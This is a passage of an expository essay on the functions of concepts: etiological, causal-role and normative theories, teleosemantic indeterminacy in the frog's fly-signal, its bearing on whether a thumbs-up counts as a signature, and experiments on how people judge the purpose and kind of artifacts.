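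The effect that led people to keep a word can also stop mattering to them. Kazankov imagines a community that introduced the word "afterlife" and kept it because it made them less afraid of death. Collective therapy then cures them of this fear, but they still use the word, now to promote the belief that people get what they deserve after they die. A conception in which everyone is forgiven would have helped to reduce their fear, but it would undermine this belief. It seems odd to say that the word's function is still to reduce a fear they no longer have.

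This is a difficulty for those who want to use etiological functions to decide how a concept should change. It doesn't refute Millikan, who wanted to explain content in non-normative terms. A mosquito's mouthparts have the function of drawing blood, whatever people think of it.

### Swampman

A historical theory also denies functions to things without a history. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the examples of a new trait that immediately helps bacteria survive and a newly invented gadget, which both seem to have functions before any selection. The extreme case is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987), in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate talks, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On a theory like Millikan's, its heart has no function and its thoughts have no content, so it isn't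 thinking about water or anything else when it says "water", which many people find impossible to believe.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, describes how the historical theorists Millikan and Papineau reply to intuitions about imaginary creatures. They say they are offering an empirical theory of what representation is, not an analysis of the ordinary concept, so such intuitions count for little against it.

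A second reply appeals to malfunction. Suppose a man has a heart attack just as his duplicate appears, and both clutch their chests. The man's heart is malfunctioning, because it isn't doing what hearts were selected for. But the duplicate's heart wasn't selected for anything. People would call it defective only because it looks human, and if they compared it with some alien species they might find nothing wrong with it. If having content similarly requires a standard for getting things right or wrong, the duplicate's thoughts have no content either. Neander adds that the duplicate can't acquire content by learning, since learning depends on perceptual capacities that evolution has already given functions. It can have at most "replica-beliefs".

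Lalor agrees that content needs a history, but thinks a very short one is enough. The duplicate might appear with its hand raised as if to shoo a fly. If there is no fly, it soon stops waving. If there is one, it keeps waving, follows the fly with its eyes and mutters about it, and Lalor argues that by then its state is about the fly. Some causal process has to explain why the structures behind a thought persist, and he sees no reason why that process can't take place within a single act as well as over generations.

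The compromise removes much of the strangeness, but it is less useful for ruling out quus, because a moment's contact with one fly fits far more rules than thousands of generations of hoverflies do. For anyone interested in concepts, the gadget is a more pressing example than Swampman, because people introduce new concepts and want to know what a concept is for before it has a record.

### What the concept contributes now

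Swampman is not a problem for the causal-role theory, because on this theory his heart has the function of pumping from its first beat. To establish a causal-role function, a researcher has to choose a system, identify one of its capacities and show how the concept contributes to that capacity. Jorem objects that this is easy for a factory that makes one product, but that legal and religious systems have no capacity that is so easy to define. These systems also have a capacity for oppression, and on this theory a concept that regularly contributes to oppression has it as one of its functions.

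Haslanger accepts this about MARRIAGE, and treats a function as something to discover before deciding whether to keep it. This is a reasonable use of the theory, but the decision then has to rest on something other than the function.

In *Deflating the functional turn in conceptual engineering*, Riggs (2021) argues that neither theory can do the three jobs conceptual engineers want it to do: explain what people are arguing about when they argue over how to use a word, explain when two concepts are about the same thing, and guide the choice of concepts. Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024) report his arguments about the first two in *Conceptual Engineering: For What Matters*.

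A couple who disagree about whether an emotional affair is "cheating" may agree on everything that happened and be arguing about how to use the word. Some philosophers say that such a couple are arguing about which behaviour the concept must cover to perform its function. But most couples have no idea why the concept persisted or what it contributes to a social system, and Riggs says they can't be disagreeing about something on which they have no views.

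A community could have a concept psychologically identical to MARRIAGE that persisted there because of quite different effects. If etiological function determined what a concept is about, theirs would be about something other than marriage, which is hard to accept. A historical theorist could reply that Putnam's speakers on Earth and Twin Earth were also psychologically alike, yet thought about different liquids. That reply is weaker here because it isn't clear what else the other community would be thinking about.

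Riggs doubts that any other theory of function would do better. He recommends that people ask what matters to them in a particular inquiry and stop looking for a general theory. Millikan could accept his first argument without changing her view, since she never used functions to explain what couples argue about.

### The authority problem

Queloz also starts from what matters to people. A conceptual engineer who proposes a concept has to explain why anyone should let it guide their thought and conduct, which Queloz calls the authority problem. An ethnographer can understand the concept of the Sabbath and know when it applies without resting on that day. The authority problem is about what reason people have to live by a concept, as those who observe the Sabbath do.

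Precision and consistency often don't give people a reason to change a concept. Michael Tooley proposed a sharper concept of a person, but if a sharper concept permitted killing infants in situations where people now find it abhorrent, most people would keep the vague one. Ronald Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Bernard Williams objected that people who lose some freedom to a just law have still lost something, and that telling them to revise their definition is disrespectful.

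On Queloz's account, producing a certain effect is a function of a concept if three conditions hold:

- Its users have a present concern, such as a need, an interest or a project.
- In favourable circumstances, applying the concept produces the effect.
- The effect helps to satisfy the concern.

If present concerns set a concept's function, they must be concerns its users would still endorse on reflection. To establish such a function, a researcher has to find out what people care about and check, across many situations, whether using the concept helps. A concept that nobody has used yet can have such a function, because it is enough that using it would help.

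This account can give a concept different functions for different people. A husband who would still want to escape punishment after careful reflection has some reason to keep the old concept of rape, and his wife has reason to reject it. Queloz accepts that a concept may have authority for one group and not another, and adds that a person's other concerns can outweigh any such reason. A gay man in a violently homophobic society may have to keep track of what counts as a "real man" purely to stay safe, although the concept frustrates much else that he cares about.

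Köhler and Veluwenkamp think this gives people's concerns too much weight. Suppose there is decisive reason to extend marriage to same-sex couples, but the change would only frustrate the concerns of some members of the community, however long they reflected. These members would be hard to persuade, but that doesn't show that the community should leave the concept as it is. Köhler and Veluwenkamp think the decision should depend on whether there are good reasons to adopt the concept, even if some people can't recognise them.

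They therefore propose normative functions. A concept has the normative function of producing an effect if using it produces that effect often enough, in the relevant circumstances, to give people a good reason to have the concept. The reason may be moral, or it may be that the concept improves understanding or makes someone's life go better. Establishing such a function takes evidence about the concept's effects and an argument about their value. For example, a society might need a concept of race only if it has racial inequalities that the concept could help remove. Protecting rapists gives nobody a good reason to have a concept, so it can't be a normative function, even if it explains the concept's whole history.

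The two accounts would pick out the same functions if people had reasons only to do what serves their own motives, as some philosophers believe. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reject that belief because it seems to excuse people whose motives are bad enough.

They also think normative functions can do the jobs Riggs set. The couple arguing about cheating have views on why the concept matters, perhaps that it marks behaviour that undermines a special relationship. And a revised concept of free will is still about the same subject if it preserves whatever made people worry about free will. But then whether the subject stays the same depends on what is really important about a concept, and people who argue about free will often disagree about that.

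### Describing a concept and recommending one

With normative functions, the move from description to recommendation is explicit. It is less obvious whether Queloz makes the same move, since his three conditions all state facts. A sociologist could establish that farmers want time to think before a contract binds them, and that having to write their names gives them this time, without taking a view on whether the law should require signatures.

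The requirement of reflection excludes concerns that depend on deception or easily corrected mistakes, even if people really have them. Queloz uses the remaining "suitably cleaned-up present concerns" to derive the functions that concepts *should* perform to serve their users well. The result is partly a recommendation, though it starts from the users' own point of view. This approach suits someone who wants to revise a concept, but it can't show what a word already meant or why people have been using it.

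Kazankov offers a more descriptive alternative. He takes a concept's function for a group to be the effects that are central to the group's motivation for keeping it, whether or not its members are aware of those effects or would approve of them. People can use a ruler to open envelopes, but few would throw theirs away if they stopped getting letters, whereas many might if they had nothing left to measure. We can test a concept similarly, by asking whether people would be much less inclined to keep it if a particular concern disappeared.

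Kazankov's account adds to the options because it lets a function be present, harmful and even impossible to perform. Kazankov takes an example from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who argued that many educated English speakers once used "race" to track biological essences that were supposed to explain people's moral and intellectual traits. There are no such essences, so the word never tracked them, but the belief that it did helped these speakers justify oppression, which is a large part of why they kept the word. Queloz's requirement of reflection would exclude this purpose. Köhler and Veluwenkamp's normative functions can never be thoroughly bad, although torture devices plainly have functions. Köhler and Veluwenkamp could answer that they are only saying what engineers should aim for, and that a critic of "race" can describe its past in other terms.

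A weakness of Kazankov's test is that people may keep a word mainly because everyone else uses it. A lawyer in 1750 could have repeated Hale's view of rape without wanting to protect husbands, and doing so would have protected them just as much.

Jorem concludes that no technical definition of function selects only the functions worth preserving, so people have to judge each use of a concept on its merits. Someone who knows that a use is valuable doesn't also need to prove that it is the concept's function in some special sense. This seems right for the practical claim that a use is valuable. A legislator who wants signatures to make people pause needs evidence that they do and an argument that the pause is worth having, but doesn't need to show that signatures spread for that reason. But a judge who has to say what "signed" means in a statute derived from a 1677 act can't settle it by showing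 that a pause would be useful today.

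## Whether a function is determinate enough to settle new cases

Suppose the judge decides that history settles what "signed" means. The history may still fit several functions equally well, and those functions may give different results in the new case. This problem, called functional indeterminacy, affects anyone who uses function to draw a boundary. Philosophers have mostly studied it with a simpler example, a frog catching flies.

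### What the frog's signal means

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, a signal in its brain makes it shoot out its tongue. In the wild the thing is often a fly, which the frog eats. But a frog will also snap at an airgun pellet. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what the signal means. The signal was false if it means "fly" or "food", but true if it means "small, dark, moving thing", in which case the frog was just unlucky.

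The frog's history fits all three. Its ancestors survived because they detected small, dark, moving things, because many of those things were flies, and because flies are food for frogs.

Several problems are mixed together here. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two of them, which he calls horizontal and vertical, from a third that he thinks is not specific to theories of content:

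- **How far along the causal chain does the content lie?** Light from the fly reaches the frog's retina before the signal occurs. Since flies usually caused that pattern of light, the pattern also helps to explain why the frog's ancestors got fed.
- **How general is the description?** The object in front of the frog is a fly, an insect, something nutritious and something small, all at once.
- **Which of several coextensive properties counts?** Properties are coextensive if exactly the same things have them. If all the small, dark, moving things in a pond were flies, and all the flies were small, dark and moving, no meal could ever have separated the two.

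Fred Dretske's example of the causal chain problem is an ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets. These pull it towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where it can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upward to its death. In that case the magnets have misled the bacterium if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field.

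### Fodor's objection

In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used coextensive properties to argue that functions can't determine content. If flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together, snapping at one helped frogs exactly as much as snapping at the other, so a biologist could describe the function either way. But if content depends on which description the biologist chooses, the theory hasn't explained content in purely natural terms.

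The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, so hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping. Selection can therefore distinguish properties that always occur together, if only one of them made a difference. Fodor later turned to properties that go together by logical necessity, such as having three sides and having three angles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleosemantics can say that these are one property with two names, or that people build the two concepts from different simpler ones.

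The reply doesn't settle what the frog's signal means, though, because detecting small, dark, moving things and getting food both made a difference. In Karen Neander's example, a genetic change in antelopes altered their haemoglobin so that it took up more oxygen. The antelopes could then move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, became healthier and had more offspring. Each of these effects helps to explain why the change spread, so we can say that the new haemoglobin was selected for any one of them, or for all of them together.

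Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, makes the point mathematically. He imagines a creature with a device in its brain that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, which makes the creature grab the thing and eat it. Most of these things are peaches. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that the device switches on ten times. Eight of the things are peaches, each worth 5 units of fitness, and the other two each cost the creature 1 unit. One can add up the benefit in two ways:

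- As a peach detector, the device has eight hits and two false alarms: (8 × 5) − (2 × 1) = 38.
- As a detector of orange round things, it has ten hits worth 3.8 units on average: 10 × 3.8 = 38.

Counting the false alarms as hits changes the average value of a hit but not the total value. The benefit that explains why the device spread is therefore the same under both descriptions.

The descriptions do differ in how often the signal is true and how useful it is when true. If the signal means "orange round thing", it is always true and a true signal is worth 3.8, whereas if it means "peach", it is true eight times in ten and a true signal is worth 5. Choosing between "small, dark, moving thing" and "food" for the frog involves a similar trade-off.

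### Rules for choosing one content

Millikan determines what the signal means by looking at its consumer, the mechanism that uses it. The frog's feeding mechanism helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue went, so the signal means "frog food". This seems to exclude contents from too early in the causal chain, such as a pattern of light, because they don't feed the frog.

But this rule can make the content too specific. Neander pointed out that a male hoverfly's chase led to offspring only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay her eggs. The rule therefore seems to imply that he misrepresents a female if a bat is about to eat her. Millikan replied that the content must also be something that the mechanism producing the signal can detect. Martínez has argued that such mechanisms can detect even these very specific conditions, in the sense of "detect" that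 Millikan needs.

Paul Pietroski raised another difficulty, using an example about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets them see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them uphill represents the absence of predators. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would go to it, and might not recognise a predator standing in front of them. Millikan accepts this result. She thinks a state can represent something other than what triggers it, as when a tortoise recognises food by how it looks, though it can't see that the food is nutritious.

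Neander looks instead at what the detector responds to. A frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favored it for doing so. On her theory the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when some with brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

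To keep patterns of light out of the content, Neander adds that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Critics have questioned whether this addition is consistent with her basic idea. Leaving food out of the content altogether also has a drawback, as Collier (2018) argues about toads in *Seeing Past Causes*. Certain cells in a toad's brain fire at worm-shaped things, including a red earthworm that tastes bad to toads. Collier thinks the content "wormy" explains how the toad's brain processes what it sees, while "prey" explains why lunging is appropriate, so both contents are correct.

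Papineau starts from desires. A desire for food has the function of getting the person fed, so that is its content. If this desire and a belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief's content is roughly the condition that would guarantee that going there satisfies the desire, which is that there is food in the fridge. But a desire for food also leads to chewing, absorbing nutrients and having children, so its function may seem too indeterminate to fix its content. Papineau answers that only the desire's "specific function" counts, which is roughly the most immediate effect that belongs to the desire itself and not to another part of the system.

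Frogs may not have beliefs and desires of this kind, and in 1998 Papineau concluded that their signals had no definite content. In 2016 he extended the idea of a specific function to simpler animals, which gave the frog's signal the content "flying insect". But it isn't clear why the specific function is to catch flying insects and not, say, only nonpoisonous ones, since the frog has no other mechanism for avoiding the poisonous ones.

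Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, applies to systems that reliably produce an outcome in varied conditions, and do so because selection, learning or their own survival stabilised it. The content depends on relations between the system's parts and the world that help it produce the outcome. These can be correlations, as with the frog's signal, or correspondences like those between a map and a city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Shea determines content in much the same way as Millikan and Papineau, so his theory should assign the frog's signal a content close to "food" or "flying insect", and may face the same problem of contents that are too specific. Shea has also suggested that some indeterminacy of this kind may be real.

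Artiga accepts Millikan's focus on the consumer. Where that leaves several candidate properties, he takes the content to be the one that best explains why the others occur together. His main example is a dragonfly whose neurons guide it to its prey. If it ate only mosquitoes, its signal would mean "mosquito", since being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, while being small doesn't explain the other properties. Similarly, a toad's signal means "fly", and a honeybee that collects water to cool its hive represents H2O, because being H2O explains why the stuff is liquid and why it cools things when it evaporates.

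Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Artiga concedes that the content is then a list, "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper" and so on, and that "bug" is only an approximate translation. The rule works best for an animal that depends on a single natural kind. Millikan's account of concepts like WATER also works best when there is a single natural kind. The rule is harder to apply to frogs with a varied diet, and harder still to apply to something like a signature, whose typical features may not share a single underlying explanation.

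### The case for accepting several contents

These philosophers agree about how frogs catch flies and why the ability spread, but they disagree about which part of that explanation to call the content of the frog's signal. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that the best explanation of this disagreement is that there is no single right answer. On this view, the signal has several contents, each a real condition that its history requires it to meet.

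On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly as a small, dark, moving thing but incorrectly as food. A biologist can still use the first description to explain what triggers the tongue and the second to explain why snapping makes sense. The biologist gives up only the claim that one of these is the sole content of the frog's representation.

The frog's signal still can't mean just anything. Nobody thinks it means "pellet" or "distant helicopter", because neither played any part in feeding the frog's ancestors. In Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus, by contrast, past use seems to allow any answer to the next sum. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls the set of contents a theory allows a representation to have its "indeterminacy profile", and stresses that even a profile with several members excludes most possible contents. But he relies on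 a distinction between natural and artificial similarities to exclude candidates like "fly before a certain date or pellet after it", as Millikan did with the quoverfly.

Disagreement among philosophers is usually weak evidence that a question has no answer, but it is stronger here because the parties accept the same biological facts. Still, some of them have reasons for their choices. Neander argues that scientists who study vision need contents about visible features, since on their theories an animal represents how a thing looks before it represents anything deeper. Artiga objects that scientists normally assign one content to a brain state, and that accepting several contents in the frog could commit us to accepting them for many states of the human brain. Bergman replies that a single content may just be a convenient shorthand that researchers choose according to what they want to explain.

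Bergman doesn't think the indeterminacy extends to human beliefs, because people use beliefs in reasoning. Suppose a frog could learn to ignore small dark things that follow the pop of an airgun. If its signal meant "small, dark, moving thing", the frog would now fail to represent things it used to represent correctly, even though it had become better at feeding itself. It seems more natural to say that the signal meant something like "food" all along. A belief also contributes to many different actions, so its content can't depend on what makes one action succeed. The only thing those actions all normally require is that the belief is true.

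Bergman admits that this argument is somewhat impressionistic, and Peter Schulte has pointed out that the signal's content might instead change as the frog learns. The argument also works less well for public concepts than for the frog. Two judges can reason with "signature" at length and still draw different conclusions from "He sent a thumbs-up", because they disagree about what has to be true for something to be a signature.

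### A test for public concepts

Bergman's argument is about mental representations, but a set of candidates can also be useful for public concepts. Call a function admissible if it fits a concept's history and use at least as well as any rival. For each admissible function, one can ask whether counting the new case as an instance would serve it. There are three possible results:

- If the answer is yes for every admissible function, the concept applies to the case.
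- If the answer is no for every admissible function, the concept doesn't apply.
- If the answers differ, the case is open.

A new case is settled if including it would serve all of the admissible functions or none of them, and open if it would serve only some. This test resembles supervaluationism, a theory of vague words on which "My mother is tall" is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making "tall" precise.

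The same test works for the frog if one asks whether its signal is true on every candidate content. When the frog snaps at a fly, the signal is true on all three candidates. When a brain-damaged frog snaps at an experimenter's hand, the signal is false on all three. When a frog snaps at a pellet, the signal is true on some candidates and false on others, so the test leaves that case open.

The following table illustrates the test by applying it to "signature". It gives simple answers where a court would need evidence, and it treats the functions of signatures as the functions of the concept, since the two are close.

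| New kind of case | Identifies the signer? | Records assent? | Makes the signer pause? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name typed into a service that checks the signer's passport and asks them to confirm each page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signature |
| A thumbs-up texted from a known phone in reply to a contract | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| A visit that a website counts without recording who the visitor was | No | No | No | Not a signature |

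The table shows that a function can settle many cases but leave the disputed one open. The website visit is too clear a case to litigate. The thumbs-up case reached the Court of Appeal partly because a thumbs-up does some of the jobs of a signature but not others.

The results depend heavily on which functions count. The UN's model law doesn't include the pause among a signature's basic functions, and without that column the thumbs-up is a signature. If the list included proving where the signer was, which the law's official guide mentions, the typed name would become an open case too, because the service doesn't show the signer's location. Adding functions to the list can leave more cases open, but never fewer.

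It may also be unclear which functions belong on the list. Bergman first defended indeterminacy by comparing it to vagueness, but he withdrew that defense in 2024. One reason was that a definite set of candidates has a sharp boundary, yet there seems to be no exact point at which a way of making "tall" precise stops being acceptable, just as there seems to be no exact height at which people become tall. The test for signatures has the same weakness, because it takes a list of admissible functions as given, and a lawyer who dislikes the result can always challenge the list.

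Another objection is that the test seems too strict even for ink signatures. Someone who scrawls their name on a courier's delivery slip hardly pauses, but nobody doubts that this is a signature. The reply is that the test should apply to kinds of mark rather than to each mark, just as the concept of knowledge covers Luigi even though he tells nobody anything. Writing one's name by hand makes people pause often enough for the practice to have this function. But the delivery slip still suggests that a mark can be a signature without doing every job that signatures do.

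The three functions may not be rivals. A signature may have one complex function, as the antelope's haemoglobin may, and the thumbs-up performs two of its three parts. Whether the thumbs-up is a signature would then depend on whether two parts are enough or all three are required. The history of signatures doesn't obviously settle how many are required.

### Whether ranking the functions helps

One could rank the functions and use the highest-ranked one to settle new cases. Carolyn Price has proposed several principles meant to pick out one correct function for each biological trait. Berent Enç agreed that teleological theories of content need determinate functions, but doubted that her principles provide them.

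Several rules could rank the functions of a signature. A rule like Papineau's would select the most immediate function, which is plausibly to connect a document with a person. A rule like Artiga's would select the function that best explains why the others go together. This might be recording assent, since people need to know who has agreed, and the law has reason to make people pause before they agree. Another rule would select the function that is hardest to serve in any other way. This might be making people pause, since phone records can identify a sender and the word "yes" can record agreement.

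Each rule gives a definite answer about the thumbs-up. It is a signature under the first two rules but not under the last. But someone who wants to know what "signature" already meant now has to say which ranking rule is correct, and the history that left the choice of function open seems to leave the choice of rule open too. The frog case has the same problem, since Millikan and Neander each have a rule that gives a fairly definite answer, and the answers differ.

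A ranking can still be useful before anyone agrees on a rule. None of these three rules gives top rank to proving where a person was, so that function never decides a case. The typed name counts as a signature under all three. Someone can apply the test again to the rules, treating a case as settled when every reasonable ranking gives the same answer. This leaves fewer cases open, although people can also disagree about which rankings are reasonable.

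Sometimes there is an independent reason to prefer one ranking. A scientist who wants to know how a toad's visual system works has reason to prefer "wormy", and one who studies what toads eat has reason to prefer "prey". A legislature can say that identification and approval are enough for a signature, after which judges no longer have to treat the pause as a rival. This closes the gap for that statute, but it does so because the legislature made a choice that the history of signatures had left open.

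That is a serious problem for the semantic claim, though not for the practical claim about function, since legislators are free to choose. If the functions of a signature were all that determined what "signed" meant, and no ranking of them was already in force, then neither side in the flax dispute was right about whether the word covered a thumbs-up. Justice Barrington-Foote could still have been right, because his main argument, that a signature must stand for the person, didn't depend on what signatures are for.

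## Experiments on whether people classify objects by intended function

Barrington-Foote's main argument depended on what people ordinarily take a signature to be, which psychologists could test. Most psychologists' experiments on function concern artifacts (things people make, such as teapots and boats). The results bear on the psychological claim that people classify new cases by what those cases are for.

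Several facts about a familiar artifact usually support the same classification. A teapot looks like a teapot, a potter made it for brewing tea, its owner uses it for that, and it holds hot water without leaking. To find out which of these facts people rely on, an experimenter has to describe an object for which they support different classifications. Some experimenters give an object the look of one kind of thing and the purpose of another, some describe an object made for one purpose but now used for another, and some vary whether the object can do its job at all. Results that seem to conflict often come from experiments that varied different things.

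### Umbrellas, sweaters and boats

In 1989 Lance Rips published an experiment about an object that looked like an umbrella, with a collapsible dome of waterproof fabric on metal struts. Its designer had intended it as a lampshade. Participants tended to classify it as a lampshade, even though they rated it as more similar to an umbrella.

Results like this encouraged the view that artifact concepts have a functional core. On this view, people recognise most boats by their looks but use function in difficult cases. Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, derived two predictions from this view: an object with the right function should belong to the category however odd it looks, and an object without that function should not, however normal it looks. They published a fuller version in 1992.

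The researchers first asked people to describe the functions of common artifacts in enough detail to distinguish each one from similar things, such as a couch from a chair. They then checked that each description brought the right artifact to mind, and did the same for physical features. Twelve kinds of artifact passed these checks. Forty people then read about objects and rated whether each belonged to its category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 for "can't decide". For example, they rated whether an object was a sweater if it was worn over a shirt to keep the arms and upper body warm, but was made of rubber, had buckles across the back, and had sleeves that ended in gloves.

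In a second experiment, 56 people read about objects with the usual features and, in most versions, an unusual function. One object was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. In one version it was for detaining dangerous criminals offshore (a related function), and in another it was for sheltering and transporting marine animals being returned to the wild (a bizarre one). In the last version it collected samples of sea life and was fully automatic, so nobody could go on board.

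| Features | Function | Mean rating | Categories above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Usual | 4.35 | 7 of 12 |
| Usual | Related | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| Usual | Bizarre | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Usual | Usual function ruled out | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

Objects with both the usual features and the usual function received average ratings of 6.58 in the first experiment and 6.54 in the second. Malt and Johnson concluded that having the function is neither necessary nor sufficient for category membership. Function still made a large difference. Ruling it out lowered the average rating by 2.4 points, and changing the features lowered it by 2.2, so the two seem to matter about equally.

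The evidence that function is not sufficient for category membership is stronger than the evidence that it is not necessary. Five of the twelve oddly built objects scored below the midpoint although they did exactly what sweaters or boats are supposed to do. But an average of 4.14 is very close to "can't decide", and people may consider a crewless vessel that collects samples a boat because "carrying people" is too narrow an account of what boats are for. Malt and Johnson reply that a wider function, such as keeping things above water, would also fit rafts and life preservers, so it would not explain how people tell boats from these other things. "Vehicle" is even harder to define this way, since a function broad enough to cover most vehicles also covers escalators.

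The descriptions also mix two kinds of function: what the thing "is used" for (in the sweater description) and what it "is made" for (in the boat description). A reader would normally assume these were the same, so the experiments show little about which matters more.

### What the maker had in mind

Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that what kind of object something is depends on what its maker intended it to be. On his theory, something is a chair if someone successfully made it with the intention that it be a chair. People can rarely ask the maker, so they judge whether the object's appearance and possible uses are best explained by someone having intended to make a chair. A chair whose leg breaks after it is made is still a chair, but a heap of splinters isn't one even if a carpenter was trying to make a chair, because the attempt failed.

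This theory can explain Malt and Johnson's results. Attached gloves and buckles across the back suggest that the maker intended to make some kind of protective suit, not a sweater. A wooden object with a sail and an anchor suggests that the maker intended to build a boat, whatever they wanted it for.

Kelemen and Carey (2007) defend a slightly different theory, that an artifact's essence is the *function* its designer intended. In their view, this function determines the artifact's surface properties, possible uses and kind. The offshore prison separates the two theories because a person can intend to make a boat while intending it to hold criminals. The prison counts as a boat under Bloom's theory, and most participants seem to have agreed, but this judgment is harder to explain if the intended function alone determines the kind.

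Bloom's theory also has a drawback, because it requires the maker to already have the concept of a boat or a chair. The theory works well enough for explaining how people sort objects in a furniture shop, but it helps much less when the makers wouldn't know whether the concept applies. For example, someone who texts a thumbs-up to accept a contract intends to accept it, but may have no intention either way about making a signature.

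In *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, Matan and Carey (2001) tested whether people classify an object by its original purpose or its present use. They described an object made for one purpose, such as making tea, but now used for another, such as watering flowers. Participants had to say whether it was a teapot or a watering can. Adults and six-year-olds went mainly by the original purpose, but four-year-olds did not. The adult result replicated an unpublished finding by Hall.

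Casler and Kelemen (2005) summarise similar results with an object that was made for stretching clothes but that someone uses every day to exercise a bad back. Five-year-olds say that it is really "for" stretching clothes, that it should be called something like a "clothes-stretcher", and that it belongs with laundry things rather than gym equipment. Kelemen and others call this way of thinking the design stance. It seems to develop during the early school years, so it can't be how the youngest children first learn to sort objects.

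These stories show how people weigh an object's history against its use when it could do either job. A teapot can water flowers well, so its physical makeup doesn't favour either answer. The stories don't show how much the maker's purpose matters when an object can't serve it.

### What the object can do

*How Children And Adults Name Broken Objects* (Kemler Nelson, Herron and Morris, 2002) compared objects that had broken with objects that looked as if they could never have worked. If people classify by intended function, they should still use the usual name for a broken object, but not for one that looks useless by design. Ten-year-olds and adults followed this pattern without prompting, even with unfamiliar kinds of object. Younger children did not, at least in the first two of the four experiments.

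Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman came to a different view in 2004, from seven experiments on how people decide what an object's function is. On their theory, known as HIPE, people reason about function with a small causal model:

- The immediate causes are the object's physical structure and what the user does with it.
- The distant causes are the object's design history and the user's goal.

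The distant causes, history and goals, should make no difference when people fully know the immediate causes. Otherwise, history and goals should matter indirectly, as clues to what the object is like and how someone will handle it.

One of their scenarios was about a homemade mop, a bundle of cloth on a long stick. The experimenters could change one element at a time, for example by replacing the cloth with plastic bags or by having the object come about by accident. Plastic bags don't soak up water, so people were much less willing to say that the object worked as a mop when its structure was changed this way. An accidental origin made little difference as long as readers knew the object's structure and read that someone used it properly.

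The two sets of results fit together fairly well, even though this finding looks like a contradiction of the design stance. In the teapot story, the object's structure allows both answers, so people use its history to decide. The mop with plastic bags is more like an object that is useless by design than one that has broken, and people also refuse to count objects that are useless by design when they care about what the designer intended. A cloth mop with a snapped handle would better test whether ability matters in its own right.

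The mop results are harder to reconcile with Bloom's theory in one respect. An object formed by accident has no maker who intended it to be a mop, so on his theory it shouldn't be one, however well it cleans. Bloom could say that the first person to pick it up and keep it for cleaning in effect made it into a mop. That may be right, but it makes the object's category depend on present use again, by counting that use as creation.

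Hampton and colleagues (2009) varied appearance, originally intended function and current function together. For artifacts, current function had more influence than appearance or original function. The influences were additive, and people tended to accept one object as a member of two contrasting categories. The choice between "teapot" and "watering can" therefore seems partly a product of the question, because participants who have to pick one name can't say that both are correct.

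### Purposes of candy companies and sacred objects

More recently Michael Prinzing, whose rule for preserving concepts relies on their functions, ran three experiments with Rose and colleagues on how ordinary people judge what something is for (*From Artifacts to Human Lives*, 2025; 3,430 participants). Participants judged purpose, not category, so the experiments test only the first half of the functional criterion. A person might agree that the purpose of some metal tubes is now to be windchimes and still call them drinking straws. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) collected both kinds of judgment from children and adults and found that the two kinds develop separately.

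In the first experiment, participants read about items that varied in whether someone had designed them for a certain use and whether people now used them that way. They then rated statements of the form "The purpose of ___ is ___" from 1 to 7. For artifacts, original design raised agreement by about 2.5 points and current use by about 2.3. The difference is too small to show that either generally matters more. Earlier studies were also divided on whether design or current use matters more.

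Results differed for social institutions, such as the Jolly Candy company, a family firm in one of the stories. Agreement rose by 3.1 points if an institution now did a certain thing, but by only 2.0 if its founders had created it for that purpose. For sacred objects, design had the larger effect, at 3.2 points compared with 1.0 for present practice.

Prinzing and colleagues suspected that this had to do with *who* designs and uses such things. Owners usually run a company after its founding, whereas in stories about sacred objects a god designs the object and humans use it. So in the third experiment they swapped the roles. In one version, an outside firm founded the candy company and the owners took over later. The owners' aims mattered about twice as much as anybody else's (3.2 points against 1.5), whether the owners came first or second. A god's aims mattered more than four times as much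 as those of humans. For artifacts, swapping the roles made almost no difference to people's judgments.

If people think of signatures as they think of companies, their view of what a signature is for would depend on whose practice they think signing is. Grain traders who text each other "yup" might think the practice belongs to the parties, while a lawyer might think it belongs to the legislature. No participant in these experiments judged a signature, but the idea would explain why two people who know the same history can disagree about what something is for.

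The second experiment used items that people now used in a way nobody had designed them for, and tested whether it mattered how well an item did the job and whether the use was morally good. When an item was good at the job, agreement that this was its purpose rose by about 0.7 points for artifacts and by about one point on average across all six types of item. Ability therefore counts, but much less than design or practice. Whether the use was morally good made very little difference. Participants were almost as willing to say that the candy company's purpose was to sell rocket pops when the pops contained an addictive drug as when they contained a nutrient. Ordinary judgments of purpose therefore allow harmful functions, which some conceptual engineers want to exclude.

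In some conditions people's answers clustered at the two ends of the scale. Individual participants' answers across the stories didn't fit a division between people who always go by design and people who always go by practice. Prinzing and colleagues suggest that each person may have two concepts of purpose, one for what a thing was made for and one for what people do with it, and use one or the other on a given occasion.

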